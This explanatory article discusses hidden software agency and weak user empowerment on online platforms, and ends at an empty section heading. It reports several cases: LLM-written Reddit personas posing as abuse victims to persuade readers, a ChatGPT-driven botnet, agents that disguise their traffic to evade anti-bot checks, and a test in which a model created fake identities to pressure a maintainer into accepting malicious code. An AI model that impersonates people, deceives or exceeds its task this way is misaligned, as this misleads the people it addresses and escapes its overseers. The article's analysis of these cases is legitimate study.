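# Hidden agency and inadequate stakeholder empowerment on platforms shared by people and software agents

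## What are hidden agency and inadequate stakeholder empowerment?

Hidden agency and inadequate stakeholder empowerment are two problems on online platforms where people and software act side by side. A platform has hidden agency when its owner, or somebody else, can exploit effects or functions that its users are not fully aware of. Stakeholder empowerment is inadequate when the people a platform affects have little practical ability to understand, influence, challenge or leave it. Both names date from 2016, when Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues published *A manifesto for conscientious design of hybrid online social systems*. They urged fellow researchers on multi-agent systems (groups of programs that interact with one another and with people) to take responsibility for what social media, online shops and games do to their users.

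### The basic terms

When someone orders a car through Uber, a program picks the driver. According to *Ethical Online AI Systems through Conscientious Design* (Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, 2021), it assigns the closest available car but favours cars with higher passenger ratings. Because no employee makes that choice for each ride, the program is a software agent, meaning a program that chooses actions towards a goal with some independence from the person or company running it. *Machine Agency in Human-Machine Networks; Impacts and Trust Implications* (Engen, Pickering and Walland, 2016) defines agency, for people and machines alike, as the capacity to act in some environment in line with a set of goals, and attributes any intention behind a machine's agency to its designers.

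The program's principal is the company it acts for. The stakeholders are everyone the platform affects, including riders, drivers, and people who never open the app, such as a taxi driver who loses fares to it. The platform also has norms, which are rules about what participants may, must or must not do, with a consequence for breaking them. For example, a driver who misses a pick-up breaks a norm.

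A hybrid online social system, or hybrid platform, is an online space with shared rules where both people and software agents act. Under Noriega and colleagues' definition, participants may come and go, answer to different principals, and be incompetent or ill-intentioned. The platform cannot see how participants make decisions and registers only the actions they take through its technology, so a person typing commands can look the same as a program sending them. A concealed agent is a software agent that others mistake for a person or do not notice.

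A driver who does not know that ratings influence the next job faces hidden agency. If the driver knows exactly how the ratings work but cannot get an unfair one removed, the problem is inadequate stakeholder empowerment, which more information would not solve.

### What the definition covers

Noriega and colleagues define hidden agency as the side-effects or functions of a system that its owner or others can exploit "without the user being fully aware of them". They include those the designer never intended. A concealed agent, such as a bot posing as a person, is one of several forms of hidden agency.

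They also use the word "agency" broadly. A system has agency if autonomous programs take part in it, if its infrastructure produces outcomes that users do not expect, or if third parties can interact with it without the users knowing or intending it. Older work on multi-agent systems assumed that the agency in a system was benevolent, whereas hidden agency amounts to what they call "hidden limits to the autonomy of the user". This effect on the user is what the cases have in common, though one could object that the definition covers any unpleasant surprise. They also name a third problem, lack of social empathy. For example, Facebook memorial pages display counts of visitors and reactions, which let everyone compare how much attention each death has drawn.

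### The OkCupid data

Noriega and colleagues use the dating site OkCupid as their example. In May 2016 two Danish master's students, Emil Kirkegaard and Julius Bjerrekær, posted a file on nearly 70,000 OkCupid users to the Open Science Framework, a site where researchers share data. The file held usernames, ages, genders, locations, personality traits and the kind of relationship or sex each person wanted, according to Zimmer (2016), in *Wired Editorial*. Vice's *70000 OkCupid users just had their data published* reported that it also held answers to the site's 2,600 most popular questions. The file contained no real names, but Noriega and colleagues thought it would be easy to identify people from their usernames and such intimate details.

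No single answer in the file was secret. Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær (2016), in *FAQ about the OKCupid dataset*, explain that any logged-in member could read another member's answer to a question after answering the same question. That is a fair exchange for a person looking for a partner, but it also lets a program work through the questions and copy the answers in bulk. The students stress that they hacked nothing and could have collected the data by copying and pasting it into a large spreadsheet. Their program must have worked from a logged-in account, but the harm did not depend on anyone mistaking it for a possible date. Many users presumably did not foresee that outsiders would collect their answers in this way, and the site's designers had probably never meant to allow it.

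The two accounts differ on why the students left out profile photos. Noriega and colleagues write that they did so for lack of storage space, not for ethical reasons. The students mention storage, but also the risk that face-recognition software would match the photos to Facebook accounts. The students wrote their account in their own defence during the public outcry, so it is weak evidence of their earlier motives, but it does show that they understood how somebody could identify the people in the data.

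The users had some say before the event. They could mark an answer as private, and the students could not collect those answers. Afterwards they had very little:

- OkCupid got the file taken down with a copyright claim, as Retraction Watch's *Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim* (2016) reported. That remedy belonged to the company. The host had already put the file behind a password once the uproar began, according to Fortune (2016).
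- The Danish data protection agency put questions to Kirkegaard and dropped the case in July 2017.
- A user who deleted an account removed the answers from the site but not from anyone's copy of the file. The students concede this, and reply that web archives keep old pages too.

Noriega and colleagues found it "very unclear" what say the users had, and they count this as insufficient stakeholder empowerment, so the case contains both problems. A plainer account of who could read and copy the answers would have dealt with the hidden agency. Empowering the users called for something else, such as a right to have the file withdrawn.

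Outsiders did the exploiting in the 2016 case, but in a 2026 court case about the same site it was the owner. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), OkCupid's owner gave the AI company Clarifai, in which OkCupid's founders had invested, access to nearly three million user photos in September 2014, along with demographic and location data. The privacy policy promised users notice and a chance to opt out before any such sharing, but the commission alleges that they got neither and that the company denied the transfer when users asked. The settlement announced by the commission bars OkCupid from misrepresenting how it handles personal data in future. Clarifai said in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos and the face-recognition models trained on them, as Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC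 scrutiny* (2026) reported. That was more than eleven years after the transfer, and it took a federal agency to bring the matter to court.

### Four things that can be hidden

Noriega and colleagues do not break down what it is that users may be unaware of. Four things are worth separating, since a platform can reveal one and leave the others in the dark:

- That software is acting at all. Some Twitter accounts are bots that pose as people, as Engen and colleagues note, but a program can also go unnoticed without any disguise, as when someone takes a ranked feed for a plain list of friends' posts.
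- Whom it acts for. A shopper may know that a program is recommending a kettle and not know that the kettle's maker pays for the recommendation.
- What it aims at. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, gives the example of a video recommender that its makers train to maximise watch time, a measure that sometimes goes by the name of user satisfaction.
- What it does to people. *The Ranking Effect* (2025), a study of attention on social media, found that people favour higher-ranked posts even though they may not consciously recognise rank as an influence on them.

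Disclosure means telling people that software is acting and, where it matters, on whose behalf and for what purpose. A "bot" label only identifies the actor as software.

Crook also suggests why that first item can stay hidden when nobody is hiding it. People recognise an agent by cues such as a body, movement that starts by itself, and persistence over time. A recommender has few of these cues, but it learns, adapts to each user and consistently pursues a target. This makes it hard to "negotiate", which for Crook means to keep achieving one's own goals while dealing with it. The weakest part of his argument is the claim that people would come to less harm if they recognised the recommender as an agent. It rests on experiments in which different descriptions of a system changed how people responded to it, and Crook calls this evidence merely suggestive.

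Hidden agency overlaps with the more familiar notions of technical opacity, deception and manipulative interface design, but is not the same as any of them. A program is technically opaque when people, sometimes including its builders, cannot explain how it gets from its inputs to its output. The OkCupid file did not require such a sophisticated program, and a chess program may be opaque even though everyone who plays it knows its goal. Deception requires somebody to create a false belief, through a statement or a misleading omission. The FTC alleged deception over the photos, but the copying in 2016 did not depend on the site having told its users anything false. Manipulative interface design uses layout and wording to push people towards a choice, for instance with a large "accept" button and a tiny "refuse". A user can see the trick and still give in out of weariness, so a design can be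 manipulative without hiding anything.

### What empowerment consists of

The manifesto illustrates stakeholder empowerment but does not define it. Empowerment is easiest to understand as several abilities, each of which a person can have or lack separately. Understanding is knowing enough about the system to act sensibly towards it. Voice is being able to tell those in charge what one thinks. Appeal is being able to have a particular decision reviewed and reversed. Exit is being able to leave without losing too much. The most demanding ability is having a say in changing the rules. Contestability, the degree to which those affected can challenge a decision or a rule and have it changed, covers both appeal and a say in the rules.

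The online game League of Legends shows how one of these can exist without the other. Noriega and colleagues recount that its maker first let selected players sit as a jury on complaints about abusive behaviour, then replaced the jury with an automated system that critics found opaque, and later let teammates award one another honours. Players can express approval of one another, but the company alone decides what counts as honourable, without including them in the discussion.

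### Two cases in which the problems come apart

Valve, the company behind the Steam game store, openly runs a program that looks for cheating software on players' computers. Steam Support's *Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC) System* describes an automated system that bans anyone who connects to a protected game server with a recognised cheat installed. Steam Support's *I've been VAC banned* describes the consequences. The ban is permanent, and the player cannot appeal. Valve will not say which program triggered the ban, and it removes mistaken bans only after its own investigation. The ban can extend to other accounts that share the player's phone number, and the player cannot move games already bought to a new account.

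A banned player thus knows that software acted, for whom, for what purpose and with what result. Valve keeps the evidence secret, arguing that the details would help only the people who write cheats. That argument has some merit, but it explains why Valve withholds the name of the program better than it explains the lack of an appeal. Valve keeps detailed records of every ban, and a reviewer could check them without showing them to the player.

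Facebook's feed in 2013 is close to the opposite case. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, showed 40 users in a laboratory everything their friends had posted, alongside the posts that had appeared in their feed. According to an account on the website Social Science Space, 62.5% of these users had been unaware of the program that selects and orders their friends' posts, or unsure about it. Forty people are too few to give a rate for Facebook as a whole, but enough to show that the ignorance was not rare. Yet Facebook at the time had a "Most Recent" setting, which sorted posts by date instead. Similarly, 44% of YouTube users in a survey cited in *The Ranking Effect* did not know that the "Not interested" button influences what the site recommends.

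Hidden agency always reduces empowerment to some extent, because an off switch is of little practical use to people who have no reason to look for it. A Facebook user in 2013, for example, mainly needed to be told that software was at work. But people can lack empowerment even when the agency is not hidden. A banned Steam player could read every help page Valve has written and still be no closer to a hearing.

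### How aware is "fully aware"?

Nobody is aware of everything that software does. A person who opens a web page does not know which server sent it or how a program compressed the pictures. Noriega and colleagues set no threshold, so the definition, read literally, counts any of this as hidden agency once someone finds a way to exploit it. Every platform would then have the problem, and the term would not distinguish one platform from another.

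A threshold for awareness can also be too low. Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær argue that OkCupid's users had no reasonable expectation of privacy, because they had accepted terms under which their information "might potentially be publicly accessible" and most had not used the private option. If one sentence in the terms of service were enough to make people aware, almost no agency would count as hidden, since terms of service mention nearly everything. Zimmer, who works on research ethics, calls "already public" an all-too-familiar refrain. In his Wired article, which Disruptive Tech Asia reposted as *OkCupid study reveals the perils of big data science*, he adds that users could restrict their profiles to logged-in members, so the dataset probably included people who had not meant to be publicly visible. Zimmer's position seems stronger, because users can know that other members may read an answer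 without knowing that a stranger may compile hundreds of their answers under their username and publish them permanently.

Two existing tests suggest where to draw the line. Under US consumer law, which the FTC invoked against OkCupid, a misleading omission is deceptive if the missing fact is material, meaning roughly that it is likely to affect a consumer's choice. Crook, writing about agents in general, suggests that what matters is recognising an agent "to the degree required to negotiate it". Both tests tie awareness to what a person could do with the knowledge. A workable rule would be that a function counts as hidden agency if somebody can exploit it, the people it affects do not know about it, and knowing would give them reason to act differently or to object. This rule excludes the compressed pictures and clearly includes the photos given to Clarifai. It very probably includes the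 2016 file too, though the evidence for that is a public outcry rather than a count of what OkCupid's users thought.

The words "or to object" cover stakeholders who are not users. A test based on consumers' choices misses them because they make no choice on the platform. Noriega and colleagues also seem to have widened their focus beyond users. In 2016 they placed the absence of hidden agency among the things that make users aware of a system, and by 2021 they had put it under responsibility, which extends to outside stakeholders.

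Unintended functions remain a difficult case, because an owner cannot disclose what it does not know. Its ignorance affects how much it is to blame more than whether users were uninformed. At OkCupid it is hardly an excuse, since the students list public write-ups of people scraping the site from August 2011 onwards. It is harder to decide whose reasons should count. Having an answer about sex visible may matter little to most members of a dating site but be a serious danger to a few, and a threshold set by the average user would leave those few out.

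## How do software agents pass unnoticed among a platform's users?

Platforms identify participants mostly by their accounts and the web traffic from their devices, neither of which reliably shows who or what decided on a post. Software can therefore go unnoticed by pretending to be a person, by working through a real person's account, or because nobody has mentioned that it is software. Even when users can see that an account is automated, they may not know who runs it.

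### Invented personas

People on a discussion forum know one another by their usernames and posts, so a program that writes well has most of what it needs to seem like a person. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can easily write such posts and invent a life story that supports the argument.

A team at the University of Zurich used language models to write comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers wanted to measure whether the comments could change people's minds. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, and neither the members nor the moderators knew about it. The researchers created 34 accounts, according to a 404 Media article that another site reposted as *Researchers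 secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. They reviewed the comments before posting them to make sure that none were harmful or unethical.

According to the moderators' public notice, the accounts' personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. To tailor each reply, the researchers also had a second model guess the gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics of the person who had started the thread, based on their earlier posts. Even a member who suspected that some accounts were bots would not have known about this profiling.

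The team measured persuasion by the community's own "delta" (∆), which the person who started a thread can award to a comment that changes their view. The Decoder reported that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. The researchers put the models' success at three to six times that of human commenters, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*.

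Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI quiet power to persuade* (2025) reports that nobody in the community flagged the accounts during those months. But Reddit's spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, so they could still post but other people no longer saw the posts. Such filters presumably respond to how an account behaves, not to whether a machine wrote its comments.

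### How moderators, Reddit and the university responded

The moderators told the community about the experiment on 26 April 2025, in a message quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). They called the experiment "psychological manipulation" and pointed out that their rules ban undisclosed AI and automated accounts. "People do not come here to discuss their views with AI", they wrote in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). They had, however, helped more than a dozen academic teams before, and they noted that OpenAI had run a similar test on an offline archive of the forum, with no unwitting participants.

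Reddit said it had not known about the experiment. It banned the accounts, and its top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the project "deeply wrong" both morally and legally, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the company also prepared legal demands against the researchers.

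The researchers replied that the university's ethics committee had approved their approach, that asking for consent beforehand was impractical, and that the benefits outweighed the risks. Retraction Watch reported that the university stood by the approval but gave the principal investigator a warning. The university also promised to investigate and to review how it assesses such studies. It told Engadget that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish the results.

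Asking for consent would have changed what the experiment measured, since people argue differently with an account they know to be a machine. But as the moderators rightly pointed out, the team could have used the offline archive instead, even if that was less realistic. The community had a rule against this conduct and could ban accounts that broke it, but concealment kept the moderators from enforcing the rule for four months. Once the members knew, they could protest, but the researchers still decided whether to publish.

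### What the deltas cannot show

A delta is one person's public statement that a comment changed their view. It does not show whether the change lasted or how the comment affected the many readers who never posted. The people who award deltas came to the forum asking for counterarguments, so the success rate may be a poor guide to how persuasive the same arguments would be in a family group chat or under a news story.

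The "three to six times" comparison with human commenters is weaker than it sounds, because the human members were not a control group. They chose which threads to answer and how much to write, and nobody tailored their replies to a profile of the reader. Some of the advantage may come from effort and consistency, which are easy to get from a language model.

Every account concealed that it was an AI, and the team ran no matching set of accounts that disclosed this. That is the study's biggest gap on the question of hidden agency, because without the comparison nobody can tell how many of the 137 deltas depended on readers believing they were talking to a person, how many on the invented biographies, and how many on arguments that would have persuaded readers anyway. A false claim to be a trauma counsellor might matter a great deal in one thread and not at all in another.

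The experiment shows that a small team could run dozens of false personas in a well-moderated community for four months, and that members publicly credited those personas with changing their minds. The members' silence does not prove that they could not have recognised the accounts. Nobody asked them to look, and some may have had doubts they kept to themselves.

### Many accounts run together

One program can run a thousand accounts almost as easily as one, and together those accounts can make it look as if many people agree.

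In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described a network of more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write their posts. The accounts used stolen images, promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites, and spread harmful comments, according to *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, a summary by Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media. They also replied to and retweeted one another, so a stranger would have seen accounts that other people apparently read and liked.

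Yang and Menczer found the network because whoever ran it had mistakenly let some accounts post ChatGPT's stock refusal, in which it calls itself an AI language model. Coordination between the accounts then revealed the network, although software meant to recognise machine-written text could not tell them from human ones. The case shows that such networks existed by 2023, but not how common they were, since the search would have missed any operator who deleted those phrases. The study also did not measure whether anyone believed the posts or lost money on the websites.

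An operator can run many accounts together without producing convincing text. In late 2023 the UK government consulted the public on its plans for a "smokefree generation", including restrictions on disposable vapes. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that 90,835 of the 118,756 responses came from bots, leaving 27,921 to analyse. Officials identified the false responses because the data did not fit the path a person would have followed through the form. Many were also duplicates, sent at high frequency from a few internet addresses.

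The count was therefore public by February 2024. In October 2026 Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, in a short report in the journal *Tobacco Control*, added what the bots had answered, using data they had obtained through a freedom of information request. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) gives the fullest account of their findings:

- Every flagged response consisted of multiple-choice answers only, with nothing in the text boxes.
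- All but two of the 90,835 answered just three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed the restrictions on disposable vapes.
- With the bots included, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. Without them, 79.6% were in favour.

The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls Maani and Gilmore's findings the first peer-reviewed evidence of such interference in a formal public health consultation. The Guardian described the senders as AI bots, but Maani and Gilmore do not name any technology, and a short script that ticks the same three boxes would have been enough. Such a script hardly counts as a software agent, since it makes almost no choices, but it would still take up places meant for people, as concealed agents do on a forum.

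Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's classification, because the department did not disclose its methods in detail and refused to release the technical data. The classification still seems fairly reliable, given that so many responses gave nearly the same answers and skipped everything else. Maani and Gilmore also could not identify who had sent the responses. They regard the pattern as consistent with earlier tobacco industry campaigns, which is a reason for suspicion but not evidence of who sent these responses.

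### A simulated community

In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test whether a group of concealed agents can move the opinion of a whole community. The Zurich experiment and the consultation could not show this, because the first tested replies to individuals and the second was a tally. The simulation began with 200 simulated Reddit users, each played by a language model and given a starting opinion taken from real discussions. He, Shen and colleagues then added 80 agents that always argued against the majority, and let everyone post for 50 rounds.

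| Topic | Stance the added agents promoted | Share holding it without them | Share holding it with them | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% | +33.2 |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% | +21.5 |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% | +12.5 |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% | +0.5 |

In their introduction, He and colleagues give the range of effects as 12.5 to 33.2 points, which leaves out feminism, where there was almost no effect. They suggest that agents can overturn a weak consensus but not a strong one, though their own figures don't fit this well. Capitalism had the largest majority of the four topics in the runs without added agents, at 89.4%, yet opinion moved most on that topic.

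In other runs, on abortion, adding five or 20 agents made no detectable difference, but adding 40 did. When the researchers withdrew 80 agents after ten rounds, one point of the shift remained at the end. When they waited until round 30, 5.5 points remained. But in a smaller group of 50 simulated people, a single agent whose posts everyone saw raised the share against abortion from 10.4% to 42.9%. Either exposure to an agent's posts matters far more than the number of agents, or the outcome depends heavily on the simulation's setup.

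This is weaker evidence than a field study, because the users whose opinions shifted were also language models. The researchers checked that their simulated users took up assigned opinions and changed them over time in roughly the way the real users had. But they checked this only for ordinary discussions, not for ones in which more than a quarter of the participants are coordinated agents, the situation the simulation is meant to predict. Real people get bored, recognise a repeated argument, complain to a moderator or leave. They also have friends and newspapers outside the forum. A language model told to play a person may give way to repetition more readily than a person would, or cling more to its assigned role, so the simulation could overstate or understate the effect. The results are a reason to run a field study with whole groups that have consented, but the percentages should not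 be read as forecasts.

### Personal agents and borrowed accounts

A software agent can pass unnoticed by using a real person's identity. A personal agent, which acts on platforms for an individual user, may work inside that user's browser, where the user has already logged in. When it orders a book or answers a message, the shop or the other person sees the user's real name and purchase history. The user knows that software is acting, but the people and companies on the other side may not.

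*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shopping site Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, a browser with a built-in agent made by the AI company Perplexity, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has argued that such assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch things for a user, and should not have to obey the instructions that websites post for automated visitors.

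Software agents that act through a person's account are partly comparable to human assistants. Nobody expects a secretary who books a flight on an employer's account to tell the airline, which still gets a paying passenger. The comparison is weaker when the other party is a person who cares whom they are talking to. Someone chatting on a dating site with a match's personal agent has been misled about who is writing, which is what matters to them, even though the account, photos and name are genuine. A human assistant could also write a user's messages, but assistants cost money, so few people had one to do it.

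### Traffic that looks like an ordinary browser's

Websites try to recognise automated visitors partly by their traffic. Each page request includes a user-agent string, a short text that identifies the visiting program and its version. The request also comes from an internet address, which may belong to a data centre or a home connection. If an agent sends the same string as the Chrome browser from a home connection, its traffic looks much like that of a person browsing there.

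Staufer and colleagues examined what the makers of 30 widely used AI agents had documented, up to the end of 2025, about how the agents identify themselves to websites and people. Only seven of the agents had a published, stable user-agent string and a published range of IP addresses that websites could use to verify them. Six explicitly used user-agent strings like Chrome's and residential or local IP addresses. One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically, so a website could use a public key to check that they came from it. Twenty-one of the 30 had no documented practice of telling people by default that they are AI.

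Some of this concealment is deliberate. The maker of Browser Use, a software agent, advertises that the agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, has documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers using generic signatures to get around blocks. But much of the concealment may occur because nobody has acted to prevent it. An agent that operates a normal browser on its user's computer sends normal browser traffic unless its makers add a marker. Likewise, a program that writes an email does not disclose that it is a program unless somebody has instructed it to.

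Staufer and colleagues write that most agents "do not disclose their AI nature", but they base this on finding no public documentation of such disclosure for 21 agents. They did not test what the agents did. Some of the 21 may disclose without their makers having documented it, and a documented practice may fail in use. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The lack of documentation still matters, because a website owner or user who wanted to know how to recognise one of these agents would mostly have had nothing to read.

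### A known bot with an unknown operator

A "bot" label does not show whom an account acts for, so an openly automated account on a housing forum could answer mortgage questions in favour of a lender that secretly pays for it. The label may even help the operator by making the account look candid.

Thirteen of the agents in the index are business software that companies use to build their own agents, and the toolmakers generally leave it to these customers to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Staufer and colleagues point out that the toolmaker cannot foresee every use of the agent, while the business that deploys it cannot inspect the underlying model. Someone who asks such an agent for advice may see only one company's name and have no way to learn whose choices shaped the answer.

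Detecting the software does not necessarily identify its principal. In the vaping consultation, officials knew in early 2024 that the responses were automated, but nearly three years later nobody has publicly identified the sender. Eunews (2026) reported that in a 2026 consultation on EU tobacco rules, companies including Philip Morris and British American Tobacco had encouraged consumers to respond, with AI-assisted tools to help them write. Customers in Philip Morris shops could scan a code to reach dozens of suggested talking points, most of them against stricter rules or about illicit trade. These senders were real people who had chosen to respond, not concealed agents, but an official reading one response could hardly tell how much of it came from the citizen and how much from the company.

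### Disguises that nobody ordered

In all of these cases a person or company chose the disguise or neglected to prevent it, but in July 2026 a model disguised itself without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had set several models a security exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of 122 runs an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Most of these actions came from Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) stated in October that no real-world harm had resulted.

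The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards that the public versions of such models have, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also explains. In some runs, a faulty task description made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. AISI warns that a few events in one test cannot show how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Anthropic still called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported.

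One possible excuse is that the model thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked into this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the situation in simulated copies. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so the excuse explains less than it seems to.

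A rule requiring principals to disclose their agents depends on the principals knowing what those agents are doing. In this incident, AISI learned of the fake identities only after its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Until then, the maintainer was better placed than AISI to see that something was wrong.

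## How does a platform's own software act on people without their knowing?

People may know that a program ranks their feed or answers their questions without knowing what it is meant to achieve or how it changes what they do. Unlike a concealed agent, a platform's own software doesn't have to pass for somebody else, and it has no account that a suspicious user could report.

### Software whose reward depends on the user

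Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, set out a simple model of how this works. They consider programs that learn from experience and that succeed only if a person does something, such as clicking, buying or going for a run. The program and the person go through the same cycle again and again:

1. The program picks an action, such as which videos to recommend and in what order, or which price to try on a shopper.
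2. The person responds, perhaps by clicking or by leaving the site. The response determines the program's reward and also reveals something about the person.
3. The program updates its picture of the person and chooses again.

To choose well, the program needs a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how much that outcome is worth to the program, and an estimate of how likely each outcome is. The expected utility of an action is then

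EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × U(a, s′)

where s is the present situation, a is the action, and s′ is a situation that might follow. The program multiplies the probability of each possible result by its utility, adds up the products, and picks the action with the highest total. Real systems usually take shortcuts and learn from past results roughly how much reward an action brings. Google's advertising software comes fairly close to the formula, though. While a page loads, it weighs what each advertiser would pay for a click against the probability that this particular user will click.

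The person also has a utility function, but it does not appear in the formula. The person's preferences affect what the program does only by helping it predict the next click. If the two utility functions favour the same outcomes, the program and the person are in effect cooperating. To the extent that the functions differ, the program and the person are competing, and the person may not realise it.

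### Trading, nudging, coercion and deception

Burr and colleagues distinguish four ways in which such a program can get a person to do what it needs:

- Trading: the program offers something the person wants because that also raises its own reward. A news site shows articles that a reader values, and gets clicks in return.
- Nudging: the program takes advantage of people's habits and mental shortcuts, for example by selecting an option in advance, without lying about the options or changing what they are worth.
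- Coercion: the program removes options or attaches conditions to them. A mild case is a promotional video that users cannot skip.
- Deception: the program leads the person to misjudge what an option is worth, as when a headline promises something that the article does not contain.

These categories describe how the software influences people, not whether they notice. Someone waiting for an unskippable video to end knows what is happening but can't do anything about it, so the problem is inadequate empowerment. Deception, by contrast, works only while the person is unaware of it. Users have trouble telling trading from nudging because both appear as recommendations. The program may not distinguish them any better, since a click shows that an item was tempting enough to open but not why.

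Nudging can also serve the person's own goals. When someone buys a fitness tracker to encourage them to exercise, its well-timed reminders nudge them towards that goal.

### A recommender that learns to favour what people regret

Suppose a woman uses a video site and would like to learn some history. The site can recommend either documentaries or clips about celebrity feuds. Its recommender gets one point for a click and nothing otherwise, so the expected utility of a recommendation is the probability that she clicks.

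The recommender has no data on a new user, so it shows her 100 documentaries and 100 clips. She clicks on 10 documentaries and 25 clips. It estimates the probability of a click at 0.10 for a documentary and 0.25 for a clip, and from then on it recommends mostly clips.

Suppose also that, the morning after, she would rate each documentary she watched at +2 and each clip at −1. A hundred recommendations of documentaries would then be worth 10 × 2 = 20 to her, and a hundred of clips 25 × −1 = −25. By choosing clips over documentaries, the recommender gains 15 clicks and leaves her 45 points worse off. It cannot detect this because nothing she does on the site registers her regret.

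The problem can also grow. After a few weeks she knows all the celebrities and clicks on 30 of every 100 clips instead of 25. Burr and colleagues call lasting changes of this kind, in what people believe or want, second-order effects. The recommender counts the extra clicks as evidence that its model of her was accurate.

These effects can occur without anyone at the site wanting them. The designers chose clicks as the reward because clicks are easy to count and often a fair sign of interest, and nothing in the program refers to feuds or regret. The same program would serve a user well if she clicked only on what she was later glad to have watched. Its influence still counts as hidden agency because the owner earns money from the extra viewing. If the company later surveys its users, learns of their regret, and keeps clicks as the reward, it does so knowingly.

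Burr and colleagues cite two findings that suggest people's clicks don't always match their wishes. Data from apps that track screen time showed that people spent the most time on the apps they most regretted using. Facebook users averaged 59 minutes a day, and 64% of them regretted it. People who install a tracking app are probably more worried about their habits than most, so the percentage may not hold for Facebook users in general.

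The other finding comes from a 2012 experiment with news headlines. Researchers trained a program on which stories readers of the BBC and other outlets clicked, then used it to rank 33 outlets by how much their headlines would appeal to the BBC's audience. The Daily Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Sun all ranked above the BBC. A recommender trained on these readers' clicks would have moved them towards those newspapers, even though they had chosen to visit the BBC's site instead.

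### Facebook's experiment on emotions

Facebook once changed its feed to see whether that would change what people wrote. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, the feed software left out some posts by the friends of 689,003 users. One group saw fewer posts containing positive words, and another fewer containing negative words. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out on a given viewing, depending on the user. For control groups, the software left out a similar share of posts at random.

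A program then counted the positive and negative words in the users' own posts. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. The largest of these effects was about 0.02 standard deviations, too small to notice in any one person.

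The experiment shows that the feed affected what people wrote, because what each person saw was assigned at random. It is weaker evidence about what they felt, since people may match the tone of their friends' posts without any change in mood. Burr and colleagues suggest that repeated rounds of such feedback might amplify the effect in the most susceptible users, but the experiment lasted only a week and did not test this.

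Facebook did not ask these users for consent to the study. The researchers relied instead on the data policy that everyone accepts when opening an account, and the journal later published an expression of concern about this. Even a user who had read the policy closely could not have learned from it that the feed was leaving out cheerful posts that week as part of an experiment.

### Did people know that software selected their feed?

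Many Facebook users at the time did not know that the platform filtered their feed. In a 2015 study by Eslami and colleagues, most of the 40 participants had been unaware of the filtering or unsure about it. The study also recorded how people reacted when they saw the posts that their feed had left out.

Some of those who had not known were surprised and angry, especially when the missing posts came from close friends and family. When a friend's posts stopped appearing, people had often wrongly assumed that the friend had chosen to exclude them. The study's title quotes a participant who had "always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]". The feed had affected what people believed about their friendships, which Facebook had presumably never intended.

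By the end of the session, many participants could see why Facebook would filter the posts. Two to six months later, participants told the researchers that they were using the site more actively and felt more in control of it. Self-reports from forty volunteers are weak evidence of a lasting benefit, but they suggest that learning about the software helped, even though Facebook had not changed it.

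A decade of public argument about "the algorithm" has probably made more people aware that platforms rank what they see. People are now more likely to overlook what the software is designed to achieve and how it affects them than the ranking itself. The best recent evidence comes from chatbots, whose users know they are dealing with software.

### Advertisements woven into a chatbot's answers

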